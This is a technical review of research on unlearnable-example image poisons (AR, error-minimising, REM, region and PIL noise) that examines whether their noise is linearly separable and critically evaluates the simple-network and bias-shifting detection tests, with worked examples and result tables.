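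Although small, the within-class similarity of 0.1232 for Err-min(S) gives a network ample information about the class. If we scale all noises to length 1, the average cosine similarity within a class equals the squared length of the class's average noise, so that average has a length of about 0.35 for Err-min(S). A new noise from the same class will have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the average, and one from another class about 0.01. If the rest of the noise were structureless, chance would move these values by only about 0.02, because the noise has 3,072 dimensions. Real noise has more structure, so the true scatter is probably larger, but the gap between 0.35 and 0.01 is wide enough to allow for that.

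### Why AR noise is learnable without being similar

Zhu and colleagues conclude from both measures that sample-wise poisons resemble class-wise ones. The cosine similarities hardly support this for AR, since they are nearly as close to zero as those of independent random noise. However, the AR network in Appendix D.3 classified 100% of held-out noises correctly.

A four-pixel example shows how this can happen. The first value of each noise is +0.03 or −0.03 with equal probability. In class 1, each later value equals the one before it, and in class 2, each later value is the negative of the one before it. Class 1 therefore contains (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) and its negative, and class 2 contains (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) and its negative. Two noises from the same class have a cosine similarity of either +1 or −1, which averages to 0. Noises from different classes always have a similarity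 of 0. Both averages are zero, just as for random noise, but a network can classify every noise correctly by comparing neighbouring values.

Real AR noise has the same symmetry. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fill the first two rows and columns with random values centred on zero, then compute each remaining value as a weighted sum of the eight other values in a 3-by-3 window. Flipping the sign of every starting value flips the sign of the whole noise, so each noise is as likely as its negative. The average similarity between noises in the same class should therefore be zero, however easy the class is to recognise.

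The noises of a class share a set of eight weights, and each class has its own set. On CIFAR-10, these weights generate all 1,024 noise values in each colour channel from 140 starting values. A filter made of a class's eight weights and a −1 gives exactly zero wherever it lies on noise from that class, because the −1 cancels the value that the weights predict. It generally gives a nonzero value on noise from other classes.

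The KL divergence could in principle detect this kind of difference, because it depends on how the noises vary as well as on their average. For AR, it is much higher between classes than within them. Its exact size means little, because half a class contains only 2,500 noises of 3,072 values each, too few for the usual formula to work without some simplification.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed more directly that the rule is enough to classify the noise. They built a three-layer network by hand, with one filter per class. The first layer applies the filters and sets negative results to zero, the second takes each filter's largest response anywhere in the image, and the third subtracts that response from 1. The matching filter's response is zero, so it scores 1, and the others score less. They generated 5,000 noises from each of ten rules, and the network classified all 50,000 correctly.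 It was never trained, so it can't have memorised any of them.

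## How easy is the noise to learn?

Researchers have used two methods to study whether the noise is easier to learn than the pictures. Some look for the simplest model that can predict the labels from the noise, and others measure how quickly an ordinary network's training loss falls.

### Linear models fitted to the noise

A linear model computes one score per class, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. It can't recognise a shape whose position varies from image to image, or compare one half of a picture with the other. If such a model predicts the labels, they must follow from a very simple pattern in the pixels.

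Yu and colleagues trained simple models on the noise from five poisons, without the pictures. A linear model reached 100% training accuracy on four of them: NTGA, error-minimising noise, error-maximising noise aimed at a chosen wrong class, and DeepConfuse, whose noise comes from a trained generator network. It reached 91.5% on error-maximising noise without a target class, but 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. A two-layer network with just 30 hidden units reached at least 99.9% on every type of noise and 70.1% on the pictures.

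They also checked whether the noise was this simple because the helper networks use ReLU, an activation function that makes a network's output piecewise linear in its input and so might make the noise linear too. After they replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function, linear models still fitted between 92.7% and 100% of the error-maximising and error-minimising noises.

A good linear fit doesn't guarantee that a network will follow the noise, though. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the linear fits on newer poisons and reached at least 99.9% accuracy on all but one, AR (discussed below). The poisons they fit this well include robust error-minimising noise (REM), the poison that failed the swap test in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*.

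### Building separable noise from scratch

If poisons work because their noise is linearly separable, any linearly separable noise should work. Yu and colleagues tested this by building noise without using a helper network or the images. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and scattered points around it, one per image, so that flat boundaries could separate the classes. Then they expanded each coordinate of a point into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and scaled the result to an average strength of 6/255. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise.

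A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting data classified 13.54% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.69% after normal training. In the same comparison, accuracy was 19.93% with error-minimising noise and 33.29% with NTGA. Only error-maximising noise lowered accuracy further, to 6.25%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for a poison to succeed, but one of their experiments contradicts this. They generated the same kind of separable points, but gave each pixel value its own coordinate instead of using patches, and trained with the standard random cropping and mirroring. Clean accuracy stayed high, so the poison failed. Moving an image by a pixel or two leaves most of an 8-by-8 patch in place, but it scrambles noise in which neighbouring pixels are unrelated. The noise was linearly separable in the stored images, but the network trained on cropped and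 mirrored copies, so a poison also needs a pattern that survives these changes.

### Linear models fitted to poisoned images

Zhu and colleagues fitted simple models to whole poisoned images, which contain both the picture and the noise. A linear model can detect faint noise in a strong picture if its weights make the picture cancel out. The checker sum in the four-pixel example does this, because it is zero for every clean picture. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so weights with alternating signs cancel much of the picture.

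The table gives training accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. CP, or contrastive poisoning, targets networks that learn from images without labels.

| Training images | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53 | 57.33 |
| Random(C) | 100.0 | 99.13 |
| Region-4 | 97.15 | 99.82 |
| Region-16 | 99.87 | 99.98 |
| Err-min(S) | 99.99 | 99.77 |
| Err-min(C) | 100.0 | 99.66 |
| NTGA | 97.39 | 99.13 |
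| CUDA | 97.89 | 80.40 |
| Error-maximising | 82.48 | 97.52 |
| RobustEM (REM) | 78.49 | 99.41 |
| AR | 46.96 | 96.75 |
| CP | 47.49 | 56.87 |

(A second table in the same paper gives 80.48% and 98.52% for error-maximising noise, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Linear models fit REM and error-maximising noise less well once it is added to images. They fit almost all of the noise on its own, but only about 80% of the poisoned images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found the same pattern, with linear models fitting 77.21% of REM images and 62.40% of error-maximising ones.

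The two papers report very different results for NTGA. Zhu and colleagues fitted 97.39% of the images, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted 31.48%, less than the 53.94% they fitted for clean images. They may have used different versions of the poison, since their ResNet-18 networks also reached very different accuracies on clean images, 10.10% and 40.78% respectively. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also trained a linear model on NTGA images and removed the ten directions its scores depended on from the images. A ResNet-18 trained on what remained reached 82.21% on clean images. That would be surprising if the linear model had missed the noise, so it is hard to reconcile with the 31.48%.

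### Using simple models to detect a poison

Zhu and colleagues use these gaps in Simple Networks Detection, which classifies a dataset as poisoned if a simple model fits more than 70% of it. They report results for 30 poisoned datasets built from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The linear version missed six and the two-layer version missed one. Neither flagged any of the three clean datasets.

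The two-layer network missed only CP, which it fitted slightly less well than clean data, so no threshold could flag CP without also flagging clean data. The paper's claim to identify all existing unlearnable examples therefore depends on its other detector, the bias-shifting noise test, which did flag CP.

Three clean datasets are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate. The detector's accuracy might well exceed 70% on clean images of something simple, such as handwritten digits. The two-layer network that Yu and colleagues fitted to clean CIFAR-10 reached 70.1%, just enough for a false alarm, even though it had about a hundredth as many hidden units as the detector.

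Scores also depend heavily on the training procedure. On clean CIFAR-100, the linear model reached 31.71% and the two-layer network 26.52%. On clean TinyImageNet, they reached 49.38% and 7.24%, although the two-layer network is large enough to reproduce the linear model exactly. Even for a linear model on clean CIFAR-10, the three papers report 46.53%, 49.9% and about 54%, so scores can be safely compared only within a paper.

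Image augmentation is one likely reason for such differences. Zhu and colleagues observe that ordinary cropping and mirroring easily break linear separability, and they recommend the two-layer network in that case. They rule out a third layer because it fits clean data too well. Under stronger augmentation, which also changes colours and rescales the crops, the two-layer network fitted 27.41% of clean images, 35.20% of Region-16 images and 27.27% of REM images, so this small network could hardly learn the noise even though it was still present.

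### How strong the noise has to be

Zhu and colleagues also varied the poison budget and fitted a linear model each time. A budget of zero means clean images.

| Budget | Region-16 | Err-min(S) | RobustEM (REM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.53 | 46.53 | 46.53 |
| 1/255 | 67.85 | 76.63 | 55.44 |
| 2/255 | 89.06 | 93.15 | 61.29 |
| 4/255 | 98.32 | 99.87 | 69.03 |
| 6/255 | 99.65 | 99.97 | 74.62 |
| 8/255 | 99.87 | 99.99 | 78.49 |

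Most of the rise for Region-16 and Err-min(S) comes by 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. REM at full strength gives about the same linear fit as Err-min(S) at 1/255, yet a ResNet-18 trained on REM reached only 25.30% on clean images, so it still works as a poison. Zhu and colleagues therefore call linear separability a sufficient but not a necessary condition for a poison. The budget table supports their claim that it is not necessary, but the patchless noise that failed under cropping and mirroring is evidence against its being sufficient.

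### Why random patterns make images separable

Zhu and colleagues also prove that random class-wise noise makes a poisoned dataset linearly separable if the images are large enough. Suppose there are *N* images in *C* classes, each with *d* pixel values between 0 and 1. Each class *k* has one pattern *v*ₖ, whose values are +ε or −ε with equal probability, independently of each other and of the pictures. Their Theorem 4.1 says that the poisoned dataset fails to be linearly separable with a probability of at most

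*NC* (2e^(−*d*ε²/18) + e^(−*d*/32)).

The proof uses the patterns themselves as the weights of a linear model. The score for class *k* is the inner product ⟨*v*ₖ, *z*⟩, which multiplies the pattern and the image *z* pixel by pixel and adds up the results. For a picture *x* of class *y* with its noise, this gives

⟨*v*ₖ, *x* + *v*ᵧ⟩ = ⟨*v*ₖ, *x*⟩ + ⟨*v*ₖ, *v*ᵧ⟩.

For the correct class, the last term is exactly *d*ε², because each of the *d* products is ε². For any other class, the products are +ε² or −ε² at random and mostly cancel. The picture term ⟨*v*ₖ, *x*⟩ also mostly cancels, because the signs in the pattern are unrelated to the picture.

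McDiarmid's inequality is a standard bound on how far a sum of independent random terms strays from its average. It shows that the pattern term for a wrong class reaches *d*ε²/4 with probability at most e^(−*d*/32), and that the picture term reaches *d*ε²/3 in either direction with probability at most 2e^(−*d*ε²/18). If neither happens for any class, the correct score is above *d*ε² − *d*ε²/3, or 8/12 of *d*ε². Every other score is below *d*ε²/3 + *d*ε²/4, or 7/12 of *d*ε², so the model picks the correct class. Adding up the failure probabilities over *N* images and *C* classes gives the bound.

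For CIFAR-10, *N* is 50,000, *C* is 10, *d* is 3,072 and ε is 8/255. Then *d*ε² is about 3.02, the first exponential term is about 1.69 and the second is negligible. Multiplied by *NC* = 500,000, the bound comes to about 845,000. A probability is never above 1, so the bound does not constrain it for CIFAR-10. With the same ε and the same number of images and classes, the bound drops below 1 only when *d* exceeds about 250,000, the size of a colour image of roughly 290 by 290 pixels. For images of CIFAR-10's size, ε would have to be about 73/255, which would make the noise plainly visible.

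In practice the linear rule works far better than this. Zhu and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 with Random(C) at 8/255, and it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned images correctly. The proof is loose partly because its condition is stricter than correct classification requires. The picture term must stay below *d*ε²/3, about 1.01, for all ten classes. For an evenly mid-grey image, the term's size is typically about 0.87, so all ten stay within the limit only about 6% of the time. But the model classifies an image correctly whenever the correct class has the highest score, even if several terms exceed the limit.

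The count of 49,963 comes from a single set of ten patterns, and another set could do better or worse. The trained linear model, which can adjust its weights to the pictures, reached 100.0%.

A companion theorem covers region noise, with the number of regions *k* replacing *d* in the exponents. Its bound is even further from being informative here, because it would need about 250,000 regions and Region-16 has only 16. The evidence that Region-16 noise is easy to learn is therefore the measured 99.87%.

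### Noise that a linear model can't fit

AR noise is the clearest counterexample to the idea that poisons work through linear separability. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear model to AR noise alone and reached 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% for clean pictures, so by this measure the noise is harder to learn. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images still reached only 13.77% accuracy on clean images.

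The four-pixel version of AR noise shows where the difficulty comes from, because each of its two classes consists of a noise and its negative. A linear model classifies a noise δ by the sign of *w*·δ + *b*, where *w* holds the weights and *b* is a constant. The values for a noise and its negative add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive for both noises in class 1 to come out positive, and negative for both in class 2 to come out negative. A linear model therefore cannot classify all four noises correctly.

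It can still get three of the four noises right, which helps explain why the score on real AR noise was 39.58% rather than the 10% expected from guessing. The same obstacle applies to real AR noise, because each noise is as likely as its negative. Fitting accidental details of the training noises may also have contributed to the score.

Linear models fitted whole AR and clean images about equally well. Zhu and colleagues' model fitted 46.96% of AR images and 46.53% of clean ones, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' fitted 53.97% of AR images and 53.94% of clean ones. With one more layer, the AR images became much easier to fit than the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues' two-layer network fitted 96.75% of AR images but only 57.33% of clean ones.

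Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that "simple" describes effective noise better than "linearly separable", because a small convolutional network, which slides the same filters across the whole image, can separate AR noise. AR noise involves no optimisation, and they suggest that linear separability is common in other poisons because an optimiser can easily find it.

This makes the "because it is easier" claim defensible, but less precise. Almost any pattern is easy for some small model, so the claim must specify a model that resembles the network being poisoned. Even then, CP may be an exception, since neither simple model could separate it from clean data.

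### How quickly the loss falls

Timing how quickly a network learns the poisoned data avoids having to choose a simple model, because the test uses the same kind of network that the poison is meant to harm. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data. They recorded the first pass after which the training loss was below 0.5. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, and a loss of 0.5 corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 61%. They call the threshold arbitrary, but note that nearly 85% of the poisons reached it within ten passes.

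They compared this time with peak accuracy, the highest clean test accuracy at any point in training. The poisons that brought the loss down sooner also had lower peak accuracy. The paper shows this in a scatter plot but gives no correlation coefficient.

The following figures show how much peak and final accuracy can differ for region noise and for P250, an error-maximising noise computed in 250 steps.

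| Poison | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 region | 75.83 | 74.79 |
| 2 regions | 34.96 | 31.14 |
| 4 regions (R4) | 24.51 | 11.45 |
| 16 regions | 24.54 | 20.32 |
| 64 regions | 33.21 | 13.00 |
| 1,024 regions (RN) | 66.58 | 11.64 |
| P250 | 57.30 | 8.15 |

P250 has the lowest final accuracy in the table, but the network had reached 57.30% by the eighth pass, before it came to rely mainly on the noise. With R4, it never got above 24.51%. With RN, the extreme case, accuracy peaked high and ended close to chance.

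The region series is the nearest thing here to a controlled experiment, because only the coarseness of the pattern changes while the budget stays the same. Single-region noise fails because it is one tint, with each of the three colour channels shifted up or down. That allows only eight tints, so at least two of the ten classes must share one. The best results come from four and 16 regions, and the peak rises again as the patches shrink further.

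How well a linear model fits the noise doesn't predict this order. A linear model fits Random(C), the same kind of noise as RN, slightly better than Region-4 (R4), at 100.0% against 97.15%. But R4 leaves the ResNet-18 far less opportunity to learn the pictures than RN does. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed the region noise to suit convolutional networks, which favour local features. They also tried smooth, wavy patterns. As they added higher frequencies, the network learned the patterns more slowly, and peak accuracy rose from 53.51% to 75.96%.

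The correlation between speed and peak accuracy is imperfect evidence, because the training loss doesn't show what the network has learned. If a poison is weak, the network has to learn the pictures to lower the loss, which takes longer and produces high clean accuracy. Slow poisons would therefore have high peaks even if their noise differed only in strength and not in how easy it is to learn. Testing the network on the noise alone after every training pass would distinguish between these explanations by showing when it learned the noise.

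A comparison by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether noise is easier to learn than pictures. Training on clean CIFAR-10 did not converge at an initial learning rate of 0.0001, which was too low, but networks trained at the same rate reached 100% training accuracy on images poisoned with error-minimising or Region-16 noise.

### Do poisoned networks become more linear?

Kalimeris and colleagues found in 2019 that a network's output closely follows the linear features of the data early in training. Zhu and colleagues cite this finding, which might connect the two measures. If it holds, linearly separable noise would be among the first things a network learns, and once the loss was near zero, further training would do little to make it learn anything more complicated.

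*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (PIL) builds a poison on this idea. It first trains a linear classifier on the clean images. Then it adjusts the noise δ for each image *x* with label *y* to reduce

λ · CE(*f*(δ), *y*) + (1 − λ) · KL(*f*(*x* − δ), uniform),

where *f* is the linear classifier and λ is 0.9. The first term, the cross-entropy loss, is small when the classifier predicts the correct label from the noise alone. The second is small when the classifier is equally unsure about all ten classes after the noise has been *subtracted* from the picture. After every step, the method cuts the noise back to the budget of 8/255. The poisoned image is *x* − δ.

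The linear classifier classifies δ as "cat", so subtracting δ from every cat picture in the training set removes linear evidence for a cat and leaves a faint negative of that evidence. A network trained on these images can learn that the negative means "cat". This resembles the misleading shortcut in the four-pixel example, where the noise was the opposite of a natural texture. A ResNet-18 trained on PIL reached 12.77% clean accuracy, slightly above chance, though we might expect accuracy below chance if the network relied only on the negative.

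Generating PIL noise for CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute on a graphics processor, while the paper reports more than 15 hours for REM. The noise comes from a linear helper model but can fool a much deeper network, which supports the idea that linear cues are enough to make a poison work, at least when they remain after augmentation.

The paper also reports that PIL and existing poisons make deep networks behave more like linear models, and suggests that this may explain why poisons work in general. The blended-image test by Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this, since the difference was nearly a hundred times smaller for the network trained on Err-min(C) than for the one trained on clean data.

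But a network could also get a low value in that test by barely responding to its input. If it gave the same output for every image, the difference would be exactly zero. This matters if the blended images were clean, because a poisoned network may give nearly the same answer to most clean images. Dividing the difference by how much the outputs vary from image to image would show whether this explains the low value. The figures also come from only one poison, a class-wise one that a linear model can separate without error.

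AR noise limits how well linearisation works as a general explanation. The AR network in Appendix D.3 classified 100% of held-out noises correctly, whereas a linear model fit less than 40% of its training noises. The network must therefore classify the noise using a non-linear function of the pixels, though it could still be more linear overall than a network trained on clean images.

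## What does adding a large constant shift show?

Zhu and colleagues call poisoned data "almost immune" to a large constant shift, such as adding 0.5 to every pixel. They base this on the shifted noise in Appendix D.3 and on the bias-shifting noise test, which trains a new network on shifted images.

### Shifting the noise alone

All seven networks in Appendix D.3 classified 100.0% of the noises correctly with 0.5 added to every pixel, and 100.0% with 0.5 subtracted.

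The main text describes the shift as "dozens of times larger" than the poison, but 0.5 is only about 16 times the budget of 8/255. The comparison also makes the test sound harder than it is. The noise lies between about −0.03 and +0.03, so adding 0.5 gives pixel values between 0.47 and 0.53, which look mid-grey with a faint pattern. The shifted noise is closer to an ordinary photograph than the noise alone, and the same networks had already classified the noise alone almost perfectly.

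Subtracting 0.5 is the harder case because it puts every pixel between −0.53 and −0.47, a range that no photograph reaches. The networks still scored 100%, so Zhu and colleagues can't have clipped these images, as image-processing code often does by replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Clipping would have made every image the same solid black, and a network that gives the same answer for every image scores 10% on a test set with ten classes of equal size.

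A constant shift need not affect a network that classifies the noise by comparing pixels. In the four-pixel example, a shift of 0.5 adds 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the checker sum. More generally, a filter with weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … applied to pixels *p*₁, *p*₂, … outputs the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. A shift of *b* changes this output by *b* times the sum of the weights, so the output stays the same if the weights add up to zero.

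The result therefore suggests that the poisoned networks recognise the noise mainly by differences between pixels or colour channels, since a network that relied on absolute brightness would have failed. This works even for Region-4, where the noise is constant within each large patch, because the patches differ from each other and each has its own tint.

Tolerance of a constant shift is weak evidence that the noise is a robust feature in any broader sense, because the shift changes only the overall brightness and preserves every difference between pixels. The lack of a control network trained on clean CIFAR-10 also matters more here. If such a network classified shifted photographs well, the tolerance would be a general property of ResNet-18 rather than specific to poisons.

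### The bias-shifting noise test

The detector starts with a labelled dataset that may or may not be poisoned, and the person running it needs neither the clean originals nor any knowledge of the noise. As Zhu and colleagues write the algorithm, it has five steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Add a constant to every pixel of every training image.
3. Initialise a new network, such as a ResNet-18.
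4. Train it on the shifted images with their labels.
5. Measure its accuracy on the validation part. Declare the dataset poisoned if accuracy exceeds 70%, and clean otherwise.

For pixel values between 0 and 1, the recommended constant is half the range, so the tests use +0.5 and −0.5. The networks train with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and, unlike those in Appendix D.3, without cropping or mirroring.

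On clean CIFAR-10, the new network reached 49.08% with a shift of −0.5 and 42.12% with a shift of +0.5. On the version poisoned with Err-min(S), it reached 97.85% and 100.0% with the same shifts. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the shift destroying the picture's features "without affecting the injected noise features". If so, a high score would mean the network had classified the noise because little else was left, but adding a constant doesn't by itself remove anything from a picture.

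### Why accuracy falls on clean images

If *z* = *x* + 0.5, then *x* = *z* − 0.5, so the shifted image contains the same information as the original. A ResNet-18 can undo most of the shift in its first layers. Its first set of filters feeds into batch normalisation, which subtracts each filter's average response over a batch of training images. A constant shift changes a filter's responses and their average by the same amount, so the subtraction removes it, except near the borders, where the network pads the image with zeros. Training on shifted images should therefore be almost the same as training on the originals.

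The drop to between 40% and 50% needs another explanation. Zhu and colleagues may have clipped the shifted images, or they may have shifted the training images but not the validation images.

Clipping destroys information wherever the shift pushes a pixel beyond the valid range. The table shows this for a fairly dark pixel and a fairly bright one, each with noise of +0.03 or −0.03.

| Original pixel | With noise | After +0.5 and clipping | After −0.5 and clipping |
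|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 or 0.27 | 0.83 or 0.77 | 0 in both cases |
| 0.7 | 0.73 or 0.67 | 1 in both cases | 0.23 or 0.17 |

A shift of +0.5 preserves a dark pixel and saturates a bright one, while a shift of −0.5 does the reverse. A saturated pixel loses both the image content and the noise, so clipping does affect the noise, contrary to Zhu and colleagues' description. The poison probably survives because it is spread over the whole image, so the unsaturated pixels still contain enough of it to identify the class.

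Clipping can even damage the noise more than the picture. Suppose we add 0.5 to the poisoned images in the four-pixel example and clip them. A class 1 picture with four bright pixels becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), and its checker sum falls from +0.12 to 0. A class 2 picture with a bright and a dark half becomes (1, 1, 0.67, 0.73), and its checker sum shrinks from −0.12 to −0.06. But the two halves still match in every class 1 picture and differ in every class 2 picture, so a network that compares the halves would still classify every picture correctly. Real photographs also keep part of their content after clipping, as when an overexposed photograph of a lorry still shows its darker parts and the outline of the saturated ones.

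The second possibility is a mismatch between training and validation. During validation, batch normalisation subtracts the averages it stored during training. If the training images were 0.5 brighter, those averages are wrong for unshifted images whenever a filter's weights don't add up to zero. For example, a filter that averages four pixels has weights that add up to 1, so its average response to unshifted images is 0.5 below the stored average. If that response normally varies by about 0.25, the error is twice the usual variation, and later layers receive values far from those they were trained on.

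This would probably hurt recognition of pictures more than of noise. Photographs can be classified partly by areas of brightness and colour, such as a pale sky behind an aeroplane. The noise can be recognised from differences between pixels, as the networks in Appendix D.3 showed. Those networks faced the same mismatch in reverse, since they trained on unshifted images and classified shifted noise.

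The paper contains evidence for both clipping and a mismatch. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues exclude shifts of −1 and +1 because these would reduce the whole image to 0 or 1, which is true only if the code clips. Their algorithm shifts the training part and leaves the validation part unchanged, but the caption of a results table in the main text describes validation images that are also shifted. The instructions published with their code include a command for the shift test, but no information about clipping or which validation images the test uses.

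The four combinations lead to different predictions for clean data:

| Clipping | Validation images | Expected effect on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| No | Shifted | Almost none |
| No | Unshifted | Accuracy falls because of the mismatch |
| Yes | Shifted | Accuracy falls because some pixels saturate |
| Yes | Unshifted | Accuracy falls for both reasons |

The first combination doesn't fit the results because it predicts about the same accuracy for every shift, whereas Zhu and colleagues report 75.69% on clean CIFAR-10 for a shift of +0.2 and 42.12% for +0.5. The remark about shifts of −1 and +1 is evidence against the second. To choose between the remaining two, we need to know whether the validation images were shifted. The CUDA results below suggest they weren't.

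The difference between the two shifts also suggests that clipping isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy was about seven points lower with a shift of +0.5 than with −0.5, although +0.5 should saturate fewer pixels because CIFAR-10 photographs are slightly darker than mid-grey on average. If accuracy depended mainly on how many pixels stayed unsaturated, +0.5 should have scored higher. This is only weak evidence, because the bright pixels might be more informative.

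A researcher could settle the question by training one ResNet-18 on clean images with a clipped shift and another on clean images with an unclipped shift, then testing both on shifted and unshifted validation images. If most of the drop comes from the mismatch, a low detector score on clean data means that the features the network learned work poorly at a different brightness, not that the shift erased the pictures. A high score on poisoned data would then show that the noise remains recognisable when the brightness changes, which Appendix D.3 tested more directly.

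### Results on three datasets

The gap between clean and poisoned data is large. Zhu and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The table gives validation accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, −0.5 | CIFAR-10, +0.5 | CIFAR-100, −0.5 | CIFAR-100, +0.5 | TinyImageNet, −0.5 | TinyImageNet, +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
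| Clean | 49.08 | 42.12 | 42.15 | 29.02 | 30.63 | 20.28 |
| Random(C) | 100.0 | 99.84 | 99.98 | 97.62 | 100.0 | 86.02 |
| Region-16 | 99.98 | 99.64 | 100.0 | 98.76 | 99.72 | 89.02 |
| Err-min(S) | 97.85 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.99 | 99.27 |
| Err-min(C) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-maximising | 99.96 | 99.20 | 97.56 | 76.02 | 98.85 | 85.22 |
| RobustEM (REM) | 99.10 | 99.40 | 97.84 | 76.00 | 94.36 | 68.59 |

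With a shift of −0.5, every poisoned dataset in this table scored at least 94%. With +0.5, the test missed REM on TinyImageNet, which scored 68.59%. That is just under the threshold but more than three times the 20.28% for clean TinyImageNet, so the miss resulted from using the same threshold for every dataset. The shift of −0.5 also gave the higher score on clean data in all three cases, by 7 to 13 points. Neither clipping nor the mismatch obviously explains this.

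REM scores high on the shift test, even though a poisoned network failed to follow its noise when *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* moved it to other images. These results don't contradict each other, because the shift test keeps the noise on the image it was made for, so a cue that depends on both the noise and the image can survive. The high scores show that a network can learn something from REM images that it couldn't learn from clean ones, but not that the noise works as a separate pattern.

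Zhu and colleagues tested further poisons on CIFAR-10 with shifts of −0.5 and +0.5. AR scored 90.96% and 99.98% respectively, NTGA scored 90.82% and 95.26%, and the one-pixel shortcut scored 98.66% and 85.13%. Adv Inducing, a poison designed to withstand adversarial training, scored 86.25% and 75.48%.

CP, which simple-network detection had missed, scored 81.31% and 78.28% with the two shifts. CUDA was the only poison in the collection that both shifts missed, scoring 13.62% and 25.08%.

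These comparisons don't directly prove that the high scores come from the noise. One could check this by disrupting the poison and seeing whether the score returns to the level of clean data. Zhu and colleagues added a second, adversarial noise, computed with a two-layer network, to data poisoned with error-maximising noise. One of their tables lists a drop from 98.52% to 37.81% under the shift test, but the column headings seem to be wrong and the drop probably belongs to the two-layer detector. In their longer table, the two-layer detector scores 98.52% on this poison and the shift test scores 99.96%.

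### Choosing the threshold and the shift

Zhu and colleagues also counted errors at different thresholds, using the same three clean and 30 poisoned datasets as for simple-network detection. A false alarm is a clean dataset declared poisoned, and a miss is a poisoned dataset declared clean.

| Threshold | False alarms, −0.5 | Misses, −0.5 | False alarms, +0.5 | Misses, +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
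| 10% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 90% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

(The last two counts for +0.5 look too low. Counting from the individual scores in the paper gives six misses at a threshold of 80% and ten at 90%.)

For a shift of −0.5, any threshold from 50% to 80% gives no false alarms and one miss (CUDA) on these datasets, because the highest clean score was 49.08% and the lowest poisoned score, apart from CUDA's, was 81.31%. For a shift of +0.5, a threshold of 50% or 60% would have caught REM on TinyImageNet, which the recommended 70% missed, without causing a false alarm.

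As with simple-network detection, three clean datasets provide little evidence about false alarms, and handwritten digits could again cause one. In black-and-white images of digits, the pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so after a shift of +0.5 and clipping they would be close to 0.5 or 1, and the digit's shape would remain intact.

The threshold also depends on the size of the shift. Zhu and colleagues tried shifts from −0.9 to +0.9 on clean CIFAR-10 and on the version poisoned with Err-min(S). With a shift of +0.2, the poisoned version scored 100.0% and the clean version 75.69%, so both would have been classified as poisoned at a threshold of 70%. A small shift doesn't impair picture recognition enough to separate the two. A large enough shift with clipping would destroy the poison as well, since a shift of +0.9 preserves differences only between pixels darker than 0.1.

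Someone testing an unfamiliar dataset doesn't know what its clean version would score. If they have trusted images of the same kind, running the same test on those would give a better threshold than a fixed 70%. Zhu and colleagues compare against clean data in this way, although their algorithm doesn't require it.

### Partly poisoned datasets

A scraped dataset may contain images from people who used a poison and people who didn't, so Zhu and colleagues poisoned between 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and ran the test with a shift of −0.5. The last column is a simple estimate, explained below.

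| Share poisoned | Random(C) | Region-16 | Err-min(S) | Err-min(C) | REM | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0 | 99.98 | 97.85 | 100.0 | 99.10 | 100.0 |
| 80% | 86.24 | 87.15 | 85.06 | 85.38 | 86.71 | 89.8 |
| 60% | 77.53 | 78.77 | 73.66 | 75.18 | 73.06 | 79.6 |
| 40% | 65.92 | 70.53 | 71.59 | 62.07 | 60.92 | 69.4 |
| 20% | 53.07 | 57.90 | 70.73 | 53.44 | 51.52 | 59.3 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the test detects a poison that covers at least 60% of the data. This holds for all five poisons in the table. At 40%, only Region-16 and Err-min(S) exceed the threshold, and only by a point or two.

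The estimate assumes that the network classifies every poisoned validation image correctly and the clean ones as well as it would after training on an entirely clean dataset. If *p* is the share of poisoned images, the expected accuracy is

100% × *p* + 49.08% × (1 − *p*).

This estimate reaches 70% when *p* is about 41%, which explains why the test starts to fail near 40%. Most of the measured scores are a few points below the estimate. One likely reason is that the network has fewer clean images to learn from. For example, when 80% of the data carry Random(C), a network that classifies all the poisoned images correctly needs only 31% accuracy on the rest to reach the measured 86.24%.

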